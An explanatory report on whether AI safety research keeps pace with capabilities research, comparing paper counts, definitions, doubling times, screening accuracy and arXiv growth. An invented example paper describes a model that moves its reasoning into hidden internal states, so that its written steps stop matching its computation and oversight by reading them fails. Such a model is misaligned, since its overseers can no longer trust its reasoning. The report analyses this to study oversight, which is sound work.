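# Can AI Safety Research Keep Up with the Growth of AI Capabilities Research?

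## What keeping pace means and how it is measured

AI safety research studies how to prevent, or at least understand, harmful behaviour and misuse of AI systems. Some researchers examine the inside of neural networks to find out how they reach their answers, while others test whether a model would help a person build a weapon. Safety is a small part of AI research, most of which aims to make systems more capable. The field publishes more papers each year than anyone can read, and some of the findings matter for safety even when the work had a different purpose. Whether safety research can keep up depends partly on what keeping up means, because researchers may publish quickly and still not know what nearby colleagues have found.

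### Where AI research appears

Many AI papers appear first as preprints, which authors put online before any journal or conference has reviewed them. The usual place is arXiv, a free server. According to CERN Courier (2026), it has long been the main channel for circulating preprints in computer science, mathematics and physics. arXiv's counter, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), showed 2,980,812 papers across all subjects on 12 March 2026. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is proper research and in a fitting category, but they do not peer-review it.

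Formal publication in AI happens mostly at a few large annual conferences. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept perhaps a quarter. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest, received 21,575 submissions, used nearly 22,000 technical reviewers and accepted 5,290 papers. Journals play a smaller part and accept papers all year round; the NeurIPS (2026) programme features 88 papers from three of them. Companies also publish technical reports on their own websites. A good deal of safety work appears on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, call central platforms for certain communities.

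*An alignment journal: features and policies* (2026), written by the people now setting up a journal for the field, finds fault with each of these outlets. It argues that conferences overrate short-term gains in capability and rush their reviewers. Forum posts spread quickly, it says, but only the most popular ones get a close expert reading, and no outlet has a strong claim to be the field's main venue.

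Nor does anyone keep an official list of safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for a basis for one and found no authoritative journal, no single category in the main repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* puts robustness, explanation and fairness under machine learning, ethics and policy under "Computers and Society", and security under cryptography. The new Alignment Journal is starting to fill the gap for a journal and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but its contents will not amount to a list of safety papers. According to *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel, and scope*, the editors want claims that would outlast any particular model or dataset, reject benchmark papers without review, and are unlikely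 to consider work on governance for now.

Anyone who wants to count safety papers first has to compile a list of them. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* (TAI stands for transformative AI) lists work that safety organisations reported when asked, along with work found through the references in review articles. Arb Research's annual review sorts about 800 links to papers and blog posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations, and then narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 by reading them. Newer counts use a language model to sort papers by title and abstract.

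### Safety research and safety-relevant results

*Safety research* is work whose stated aim is to prevent or understand harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems. Sources differ on what this includes. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, which covers robustness to bad data, explanations of a model's outputs and unwanted bias. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers only technical work, leaving out law and politics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It puts the reliability of narrower models in a separate class, and discrimination under ethics.

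These choices change the totals a great deal. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 among the 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Part of the gap arises because ETO's corpus extends far beyond conferences. Silva and Oduro made a fairer comparison with Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which sorted papers from overlapping conferences. The two teams agreed closely on which papers belong to AI ethics but disagreed on safety, because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety.

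The *capabilities literature* is published AI research whose main aim is to make systems more capable, efficient or general. Some counts treat it as a separate category. For example, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post on three large conferences, labels it "general capabilities".

Neither label determines whether a finding matters for safety. In an invented example, *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning* trains a language model to do most of its reasoning in internal numerical states instead of written steps. The abstract reports 40% less computation at equal accuracy, and the word "safety" appears nowhere in the paper. According to a table in the appendix, the old model's written steps matched the computation that produced the answer in 80% of cases, while the new model's few remaining steps matched in 35%. People who oversee models by reading their written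 reasoning would have to rethink their method.

That table holds a *safety-relevant result*, meaning a finding that should change what safety researchers believe or do, whether or not its paper mentions safety. Yet each of these counts would probably leave the paper out. ETO excludes work on general accuracy or efficiency, though it grants that such work "may have some indirect relevance". A search for "safe", "robust" and "align" would miss the paper, and a language model given only the title and abstract has no access to the appendix. Conversely, some papers declare a safety aim but contain no safety-relevant result, for instance because they run a well-known attack on one more model and get the expected result.

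### Output, awareness and uptake

Keeping pace can mean three things. Safety researchers keep pace in *output* if they publish as fast as other AI researchers. They keep pace in *awareness* if they know what others have found, and in *uptake* if they and the people who build AI systems act on those findings.

Suppose that over five years, safety papers grow from 200 to 1,600 a year, while all AI papers grow from 4,000 to 16,000. Safety's share doubles from 5% to 10%, so the field passes the output test. But suppose a hard-working researcher reads 200 papers a year throughout. That covers every safety paper at the start, but only one in eight five years later. Over the same period, the other AI papers, where *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning* would appear, grow from 3,800 to 14,400 a year. Unless researchers divide the reading and share what they learn, they fail on awareness even as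 their output grows. A different field could publish too little to pass the output test, yet run a shared digest so good that nobody misses anything.

A *missed finding* is a published safety-relevant result that the people who needed it did not know of when they needed it. The timing matters because a team that discovers a result a year after choosing its method has still lost that year. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives a small real example of trouble finding research. Its author, a newcomer, saw no clear way to find the papers relevant to a project and had an AI model build a database of them. One newcomer's experience does not show how easily established researchers find papers, since they have colleagues to ask.

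Awareness does not guarantee uptake either. Even if every oversight team read the appendix table in the invented paper, a company might still release the new model because it costs less to run and nobody has a better way to monitor it. Slow uptake is not always a failure. If the 35% comes from a single experiment, it may be right to wait for someone to repeat the experiment. Uptake is probably the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe because much of it happens inside companies.

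### Doubling time

The output test needs a measure of growth that works for literatures of very different sizes. The usual one is the doubling time, the number of years in which the yearly count of papers doubles. If the count rises from N₁ to N₂ over t years, then

doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives figures for five leading AI conferences: 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The ratio is 9.97, its logarithm 2.30, and the doubling time 10 × 0.693 ÷ 2.30, or about three years. One of the five conferences did not meet in 2014, so the starting figure is too low for a strict comparison and the growth looks a little faster than it was. The formula also assumes steady growth. If a count stood still for eight years and then shot up, the formula would smooth that away.

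A small literature can double faster than a large one and still fall further behind in absolute numbers. If safety papers go from 10 to 40 while other papers go from 1,000 to 2,000, safety papers double twice as fast, but the gap widens from 990 papers to 1,960.

### Recall, precision, specificity and prevalence

Awareness depends on finding the relevant papers among many irrelevant ones. *Screening* means deciding which retrieved papers are relevant, based on the title and abstract or on the full text. A person or a program can do it. A *search agent* is an AI system that runs its own literature searches, chooses papers and writes a summary.

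Imagine 100 papers, 10 of them relevant, and a screen that keeps 17.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen keeps | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Screen rejects | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Prevalence* is the share of screened papers that are relevant, here 10 of 100, or 10%. *Recall*, known as sensitivity in medical studies, is the share of relevant papers that the screen keeps, 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of kept papers that are relevant, 8 of 17, or 47%. *Specificity* is the share of irrelevant papers that the screen rejects, 81 of 90, or 90%.

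Low recall means missed findings and low precision means wasted reading, and a screen can usually be adjusted to raise one if the other is allowed to fall. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide because a screen that rejected all 100 papers would be right 90% of the time but miss all 10 relevant ones.

Precision also falls as relevant papers become rarer, even if the screen's error rates stay the same. If the same screen is applied to 1,000 papers of which 10 are relevant, a prevalence of 1%, it still finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly keeps 99 of the 990 irrelevant ones, so precision drops to 8 of 107, about 7%. This matters when screening the capabilities literature for safety-relevant results, which are likely to be rare there.

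Recall is much harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can check precision by reading the papers the screen kept, but checking recall requires knowing which relevant papers it rejected, and there is no official list to compare against. Silva and Oduro tuned their first screen for recall by telling the model to keep a paper when unsure, and a second pass then cut 3,172 safety candidates to 2,182. If the second pass judged correctly, the first had a precision of 69%, but its recall can't be calculated from these numbers. Compilers sometimes learn about missing papers by luck. In the discussion of *IAPS: mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a reader pointed out that some interpretability papers from Google DeepMind were missing, and the compilers asked for the links.

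### Citation concentration

If researchers all read and cite the same few papers, a new result may go unnoticed however well it is published. *Citation concentration* is the degree to which citations go to a few papers. It is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all papers have equal shares, to nearly 1, when almost all citations go to one paper. The coefficient is the average difference in citations across all possible pairs of papers (counting each pair in both orders, and each paper with itself), divided by twice the average number of citations per paper. The examples below divide 100 citations among five papers in three ways.

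| | A | B | C | D | E | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Uneven shares | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0.70 |
| One paper takes all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 |

In the middle row, the average difference is 27.84. Dividing it by 40, twice the mean, gives a coefficient of 0.70. The coefficient cannot exceed 0.80 with only five papers, but it can come close to 1 with thousands. Adding a sixth, uncited paper to the middle row raises it to 0.75, even though citing habits have not changed.

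An average doesn't show how unevenly citations are spread across articles. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48 citations each. But 1,643 of the 11,829 rank among the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide, and those average 235. These figures imply that this 14% of the American articles received about two thirds of the citations, and that the rest average about 18.

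### What the counts leave out

Some research is never counted. ETO's *Documentation* notes that its figures cover only public, English-language articles, and that military and commercial research may never be written up. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which it describes as a large part of the field.

A paper count gives a careful experiment and a hasty one the same weight. This matters more now that people can use language models to produce papers with little effort. The Decoder reports that arXiv asks authors of computer-science review articles for proof of acceptance elsewhere, after a surge of submissions that arXiv considered little more than annotated bibliographies. Review articles help other people keep up with research, so a surge of poor ones does harm beyond inflating the count.

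Citations are weak evidence that a paper has been read. Authors can cite a paper they have only skimmed, and some now cite papers that do not exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) describes a one-year arXiv ban for people who submit unchecked language-model errors, such as invented references. People also read papers without citing them. For example, an engineer might change a safeguard because of a preprint, and no citation index would record it.

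Importance is even harder to measure. A paper may be highly cited only because it supplied a convenient benchmark, and a result that ought to change practice may have few citations because it came out last month. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* leaves out one desired measure, a score for each paper's bearing on existential risk, because language models judged it poorly and in some cases human judgements contradicted each other too.

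## The main answers and where they part

People give four main answers to whether safety research can keep up. Some think the gap between capabilities and safety is widening, while others point to safety's growing share of conference papers. Others expect AI tools to take over reading the papers, and some researchers think reading was never the main difficulty. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different tests of keeping up.

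### The gap is widening

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People can learn from most disasters and try again, but nobody could do so if an AI system killed everyone. Safety would therefore have to work on the first critical try, which he considers an extraordinary demand on any science. He thinks researchers are taking far less care than the problem requires, and that the field would be shut down tomorrow if it were held even to the standards for an ordinary road bridge. He concludes that humanity is not on course to be ready in any reasonable time.

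Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the claim that failure would be final. Someone who expects advanced AI to fail in small, recoverable ways can accept some lag in safety research, because many other technologies became safe through accidents and repairs. Yudkowsky thinks a lag at the critical moment would be fatal, and that safety papers make no difference, however many there are, unless they solve the problem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist with similar fears, also claims that capabilities improve exponentially or faster, while progress in safety is "linear or constant".

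Analysts at ETO reach a similar-sounding conclusion by counting papers. Safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, but AI research as a whole also grew, and safety still made up only about 2% of it, which they call a drop in the bucket. A narrower definition of safety research would probably give a smaller share. The 2% figure alone doesn't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing, since a small share can still be rising. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the data to 2024 but doesn't give a new share for safety.

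More recent versions of the argument concern money and safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. It reports that revenue from the most capable models grew by over 400% in a year, which gives companies a strong reason to keep building. The document is partly meant to attract funding for safety research, so independent spending figures would make its claim more convincing. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index report* extends the worry beyond research to governance, education and evaluation methods, all of which its editors think are struggling to keep up with the technology.

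Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, is more hopeful about the trend. He writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of using them. The graphs are fake because they show his intuitions rather than measurements.

Measurement is where the whole argument is thin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the gap, G, as the difference between what AI can do and what people can control:

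G = C_AI − C_control

By definition, the gap grows whenever capability rises faster than control. The paper states explicitly that this is not evidence that capabilities are outpacing control. To show that, someone would have to measure both on the same fixed scale. Suppose that, on such a scale, capability rose from 40 to 60 over a year while control rose from 35 to 50. The gap would double from 5 to 10. A society that could tolerate a gap of 12 would still be safe for the time being, while one that could tolerate only 3 would have been unsafe before the year began. So anyone arguing that the gap is dangerous needs to know how large a gap is tolerable, as well as the trend.

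### Safety is catching up in published research

The people who counted papers at three large machine-learning conferences are more optimistic. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which they see as substantial growth. Safety therefore passes the output test at these conferences.

This counts as catching up in a wider sense only if the three conferences resemble the rest of the literature, a language model sorted the papers correctly from their titles and abstracts, and the additional papers contain something worth knowing. The compilers are careful about the first condition and present their figures as showing safety's place in mainstream AI research, not the safety field as a whole.

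They also doubt the value of the new papers. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established safety organisations. In 2019 the compilers could link five of the nine safety papers to an organisation or funder on their list, but in 2026 they could link only 150 of 954. They recommend improving the quality and relevance of research, not just producing more of it. The influx could mean that ordinary machine-learning researchers have started to take safety seriously, or that they have learned to describe their usual work in terms of safety. A classifier that reads only abstracts would have trouble telling the difference.

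Silva and Oduro found a similar rise in a larger set of conferences, from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. They are critics with no wish to praise the field, but their argument that safety has overshadowed research on AI ethics also depends on safety having grown. They criticize the content of the safety papers, about 94% of which rely on automated metrics. Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. A researcher who cares mainly about future loss of control might not mind that so few mention these harms. The reliance on automated metrics is harder to dismiss, because an automated score can improve without the system becoming any safer in use.

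### AI tools can do the reading

The Guardrail (2026), a website and weekly digest of safety research, uses a language model to screen new arXiv papers every day, because its builder found the volume of possibly relevant papers overwhelming. The model rates each paper's relevance to safety and summarizes its abstract in a sentence or two. The digest covered 978 papers in the week of 16 March 2026 and 856 the week after, and selected ten each time, which leaves a subscriber who trusts the selection about 1% of the papers to look at.

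*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* raises a different problem. Its author thinks most of the nearly 4,000 papers in the resulting database are not substantive, because academics get good jobs by publishing novel papers that other academics cite, whether or not the work makes a catastrophe less likely. The volume makes the good work harder to find. The database keeps a short record of each paper so that an AI model can go through all of them and pick out those worth reading in full for a particular problem. The author reports that this has been quite helpful in planning new projects.

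Such tools can solve the problem only if they collect the documents that contain the important results, recognise those results from the parts they read, and miss very little. Someone also has to follow up what they find. The database began with about 350 papers, and its author then added papers that cited at least three of them. The invented paper *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning*, whose authors had no interest in safety, would probably never have been included. The Guardrail's builder believes that the model catches most things but concedes that it misses some and wrongly flags others.

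In a broader version of this answer, AI does the research as well as the reading. In *AI for AI Safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI speeds up work on capabilities and another in which it speeds up work on safety. He expects abundant, fast AI labour to accelerate capabilities by default. He argues that safety will fall behind unless it benefits to a comparable degree, at least if the safety problems are fairly hard and nobody greatly restrains capabilities.

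It is unclear whether AI will help safety research as much as capabilities research. Carlsmith has pointed out that AI can help most where researchers can measure their success with a number, less where they have to run and interpret experiments, and least where they can only think. Researchers can measure progress this way in much capabilities work and in some safety work, such as finding prompts that break a model's safeguards, but not in working out which dangers to prepare for.

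*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) gives two reasons not to wait for an AI scientist. Barak expects no clear gap between when AI can do expert research and when powerful AI agents are used at large scale, so an AI scientist would arrive too late to help prepare for those agents. He also doubts that there is one brilliant idea left for it to discover. Neither objection applies to a tool that finds papers, because researchers can benefit from it as soon as it works.

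### Reading is not the main constraint

Barak himself thinks safety needs computing power and many rounds of experiments. Researchers have to find ways to turn more computation into models that follow intentions, tell the truth and monitor other models. If he is right, a researcher who had read every paper would still lack most of what the field needs, because nobody has run the experiments yet.

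Others put access to strong models first. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research has to take place on "frontier" systems, the most capable ones at any given time. It reasons that some dangers, such as deception, appear only in highly capable models, and that some safety techniques work only at that scale. If so, research on much weaker models has limited value, and safety research needs an institution that can afford large models and gives priority to safety. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed a change in methods. He therefore considers staying close to the frontier perhaps its top priority for the present stage, subject to its safety rules. Because Anthropic makes its money from frontier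 models, such as its Claude models, the premises of this argument need support from people without that financial interest.

Published evaluations tend to lag behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. It found that the typical paper used a model much weaker than the best one available at the time, and that the gap was growing. It did not establish why, and slow publication could produce the same pattern as lack of access. The papers it reviewed also concern applied uses of AI, so the results may not carry over to safety research.

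Theorists see a different shortage. One argued in May 2026 that mathematics done by AI could benefit safety more than capabilities, but that almost nobody was building the means to turn more than $100 million of computing credit into safety-relevant results. On this view, even the best access to models would help little until people had decided what to prove.

For some dangers, the research may already be good enough. Casper and Mindermann say the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images is comparatively mature, but that the field lacks common standards, adoption by companies and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

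### Does safety progress need capabilities progress?

The argument over access is part of a larger dispute about whether safety research depends on progress in capabilities. One hypothesis is that it does, because researchers can study some dangers and use some techniques only once models are capable enough. Another is that safety research can advance through theory and work on weaker models, while more capable models bring new dangers and contribute little to the remedies. A pause in AI development would slow safety research under the first hypothesis, but give it time to catch up under the second.

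Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended a form of the first hypothesis in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, though he also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities. Opponents of a pause add that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on alignment had nothing like a general-purpose AI to examine and spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments. Critics reply that the companies use these arguments as a respectable excuse for building what they already wanted to build for profit and status.

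The two hypotheses predict different publication records. If safety research needs frontier models, important results should appear soon after new capabilities, mostly from companies with private models. If it doesn't, universities and non-profits should be making important discoveries on older models that anyone can download. One forum analyst collected 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 and used a language model to rate how far each one's central result depended on frontier models, which it could do for 477 of them.

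| Dependence on frontier models | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|
| No AI model needed | 12.4% |
| Weaker models were enough | 52.0% |
| Stronger models helped but were not essential | 32.9% |
| Frontier model essential | 2.7% |

Among the most-cited quarter, the share that needed a frontier model was higher but still small, at 7.3%. Subfields differed widely. All 43 theory papers fell into the first two rows, while most model evaluations benefited from stronger models. The ratings are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand, agreed exactly with five, and differed by one level on the rest.

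These figures count against the claim that most safety research needs a frontier model, but less strongly than they appear to. They leave out unpublished work inside companies, and projects that needed a frontier model but couldn't get one usually produce no paper. The figures are also little help in judging whether safety research needs capabilities to progress over time. A model that counted as weak in 2024 would have been far beyond anything available in 2019, so a study that used it still depended on earlier progress. Consistent with this, 88% of the papers before 2023 needed no model or only a weaker one, but the share was 61% in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived, and has barely moved since. Past progress seems to have made new kinds of safety research possible, but that doesn't show that the next advance will do the same. A supporter of a pause could accept all of this and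 still argue that researchers have plenty to do with the models they already have.

### Which disagreements are real

The table shows what each answer is about.

| Answer | Test of keeping pace | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is widening (Yudkowsky) | None of the three directly | Ability to control AI with AI's abilities |
| The gap is widening (ETO) | Output | Safety papers with all AI papers |
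| Safety is catching up | Output | Safety papers with other conference papers |
| AI tools can do the reading | Awareness | Relevant papers found with relevant papers published |
| Reading is not the main constraint | Uptake, and output of useful results | Gains from reading with gains from access, testing or theory |

Yudkowsky could accept every figure in the conference counts without changing his mind, because a field can publish more each year and still not know how to control the systems that others are building. ETO and the conference counters both measure safety research's share of published papers, but they use different definitions, collections of papers and years. Safety research can therefore have a low share of all AI research up to 2023 and a rising share of conference papers up to 2026.

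The clearest conflict is between people who build reading tools and people who think reading matters little. The two groups could agree that a tool works, but they would disagree about whether the next grant would do more good funding it or paying for access to a strong model.

### Five points of disagreement

The answers differ first on relative growth. If safety papers, counted under a single definition, are multiplying faster than other AI papers across preprints, journals and conferences, then safety is catching up in output. If the rise appears only at a few conferences, ETO's reading is the better one. Safety could also gain on AI research as a whole and still fall behind research on large language models, the systems many safety researchers most need to understand. ETO reports that research on these models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, much faster than its figure for safety, although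 the two figures cover slightly different years.

People also disagree about whether a growing literature hides new results. As the field expands, citations might concentrate on the same old papers, so that important new findings wait years for attention. In that case, researchers' awareness of new work is getting worse even as output rises, and reading tools would be useful. If researchers instead hear about important results within weeks from colleagues and forums, the tools save some time but change little else, and the main constraint is more likely to be something other than awareness.

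The answers also depend on where safety-relevant results appear. Counting declared safety papers is a fair guide to the field's knowledge only if those papers contain most of the relevant results. *You Should Go to ML Conferences*, a 2024 forum post, offers a personal guess that conferences contain perhaps two or three times as much relevant work on present-day AI methods as the safety forums do. Roytburg and Miller describe safety and ethics research as two largely parallel tracks, which suggests that safety researchers may be missing useful work in the ethics literature. If many important results are in the capabilities literature, growth in safety papers is weaker evidence that safety research is keeping up, and a reading tool has to screen far more than papers with "safety" in the abstract. If the results are mainly inside companies, researchers need access to them, which no reading tool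 can provide.

The accuracy of AI tools is the easiest of the five to test directly. Researchers could assemble a set of papers that experts agree are relevant, including some whose abstracts don't mention safety, and measure how many a tool finds. If it found most papers of both kinds with few false positives, that would support the people who want AI to do the reading. A tool that found only the papers whose abstracts mention safety would still help newcomers but leave the harder part of the problem unsolved.

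Finally, they disagree about how much harm missed findings do. Cases in which a team lost months or released a dangerous system because nobody had seen a published result would show that better reading is worth paying for. If people knew of the result but could not test it or had no reason to act on it, that would suggest that reading is not the main constraint. Casper and Mindermann's remark about preventable incidents seems to support this second view, but the developers may not have known that a preventive method existed. Interpreting those incidents would require finding out what the developers knew at the time.

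## Is safety research growing as fast as the rest of AI research?

Safety research gains on the rest of AI research in output only if its number of papers grows at a faster rate. No single count can show whether it does, so this section draws on arXiv submission records, three counts of safety papers, and a rough count of safety researchers.

### How fast the whole literature is growing

According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. These figures cover every subject on the server. The formula for doubling time gives

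2016 to 2024: 8 × 0.693 ÷ ln(20,569 ÷ 9,869) = about 7.5 years

2024 to 2026: 2 × 0.693 ÷ ln(40,363 ÷ 20,569) = about 2 years

The change was probably more sudden than even the second figure indicates. Physics Today reported an average of roughly 24,000 submissions a month when the server held nearly 3 million preprints, in early 2026. On that basis, submissions rose by about a sixth in the year and a half after September 2024 and by about two thirds in the next half-year. The comparison is loose because it sets an average month against a record one, but most of the increase seems to have come during 2026.

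闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. A sixfold rise in two years means a doubling time of about nine months. Gault (2026) reports the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, which is probably a mistake, because computer science is too large a part of arXiv to grow sixfold while the total only doubles.

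cs.AI is also a poor stand-in for AI research. Machine learning, language processing and computer vision have categories of their own, and authors choose where to file a paper. Someone who builds software agents from language models might have chosen machine learning in 2024 and cs.AI in 2026. Part of the sixfold rise may therefore come from a change in filing habits.

### The cap on submissions

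On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month across all categories. Rejected papers count toward the limit, 闻乐 explains, but papers withdrawn by the submitter before they appear do not. The limit applies only to the person who submits, so five co-authors could submit ten papers a month by taking turns. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out a reasonable rate for authors who use AI. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

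Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. One month is too short to tell whether the cap held back a larger rise or had little effect because few authors submit more than two papers a month. Either way, arXiv's totals now depend on its rules as well as on how much people write, which makes them a worse measure of growth.

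arXiv blames a small proportion of authors for much of the strain. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, argues that the cap is poorly targeted because it also restricts a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, while a business that sells fake papers can get around it by switching submitters. Avasthi would prefer to have software check whether a paper's statistics match its data, and to let papers with open data and code through faster.

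### How much of the growth is AI-written

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates how many arXiv papers a language model wrote. It uses two methods, mainly on titles and abstracts. The first, a commercial detector called Pangram, judges each paper separately. The second estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection of papers from its adjectives. The table gives the results for computer science, with surveys and position papers counted as "reviews".

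| Type of paper | Method | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Research papers | Adjectives | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews | Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Reviews | Adjectives | 12.9% | 28.2% |

To check for false positives, Elazar and Antoniak ran both methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them. Pangram flagged none of them, while the adjective method flagged 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of research papers. The figures in the table are corrected for this. The two methods give different estimates of how common AI writing is, but both show that it became much more common within two years. Because research papers far outnumber reviews, there are almost six AI-written research papers for every AI-written review. arXiv's earlier restriction on reviews therefore applied to a small part of the AI-written papers.

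Suppose a field's yearly output rises from 1,000 papers to 1,500 while the share that Pangram flags rises from 2.7% to 23.3%. Total output grows by 50%, but the number of unflagged papers grows by only 18%, from 973 to about 1,150. The 32-percentage-point difference can't all be attributed to AI, because many researchers with flagged papers would have written the same paper more slowly by hand. Neither method can distinguish a researcher who ran a careful experiment and had a model write the abstract from someone who had a model invent the experiment.

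AI tools make it easy to fabricate research. 闻乐 describes how Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction, used an AI writing tool to produce, in 54 seconds, a paper about an experiment that never took place. But arXiv's own complaints are mostly about thin papers of narrow scope and single studies split into several papers. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, expects AI to bring many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about. Avasthi answers that a narrow paper can be useful, since a negative result or a small change of method may help another laboratory. No one has measured what proportion of the new papers fits either description.

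AI writing would distort the comparison between safety and the rest of AI research only if one field used it more than the other. Elazar and Antoniak's breakdown by category gives some reason to suspect that safety researchers use it more. The AI-written share was 20.2% in Computers and Society, which includes much work on ethics and policy, and 13.8% in Cryptography and Security, compared with 9.9% in machine learning and 7.0% in computer vision. Part of the difference is due to the large number of reviews in Computers and Society. Safety papers are spread across all four categories, so these figures don't give a rate for safety itself.

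### Three counts of safety papers

ETO's count covers the widest literature. ETO trained a model to find articles that fit a very broad definition of safety in a corpus of hundreds of millions of articles on all subjects. It reported 312% growth from 2018 to 2023, which means the number of safety articles doubled about every two and a half years. Safety made up about 2% of AI articles over the period.

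ETO's *Research Almanac*, a public dashboard last updated in August 2026, now covers 2019 to 2024, and its figures imply that safety makes up about 2.8% of AI research. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO also reports nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles overall. Because "roughly 10%" could easily mean 9% or 11%, safety's share might be anywhere from about 2.5% to 3.1%. ETO has revised its corpus since the earlier estimate of 2%, so the difference between 2% and 2.8% is weak evidence that safety's share has risen.

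In the same data, safety research grew somewhat faster than research on AI in medicine but far more slowly than research on large language models. Articles on AI in medicine grew 213% between 2019 and 2024, doubling every three years. Articles on large language models numbered more than 130,000 and doubled about every year and a half.

The two conference counts use narrower definitions and show faster growth. One covers NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its compilers sorted 55,794 accepted papers, with these results:

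| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety's share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% | 11 |

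Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers doubled about every 11 months, while the number of other papers doubled about every three years. The 11-month figure is sensitive to a few borderline decisions about which papers to count in 2019, when there were only nine safety papers. But most of the growth came later, with the largest jump between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled.

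The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, so growth in safety papers appears to have slowed. Silva and Oduro list 7,033 papers accepted at ICML and ICLR in 2025. If 6.1% of those were safety papers, the same share as at the three conferences combined, there were about 430, compared with 999 at the same two conferences in 2026. Safety papers would then have multiplied by 2.3 in a year, while other papers multiplied by about 1.7. The assumption is reasonable because the compilers found similar shares at all three conferences.

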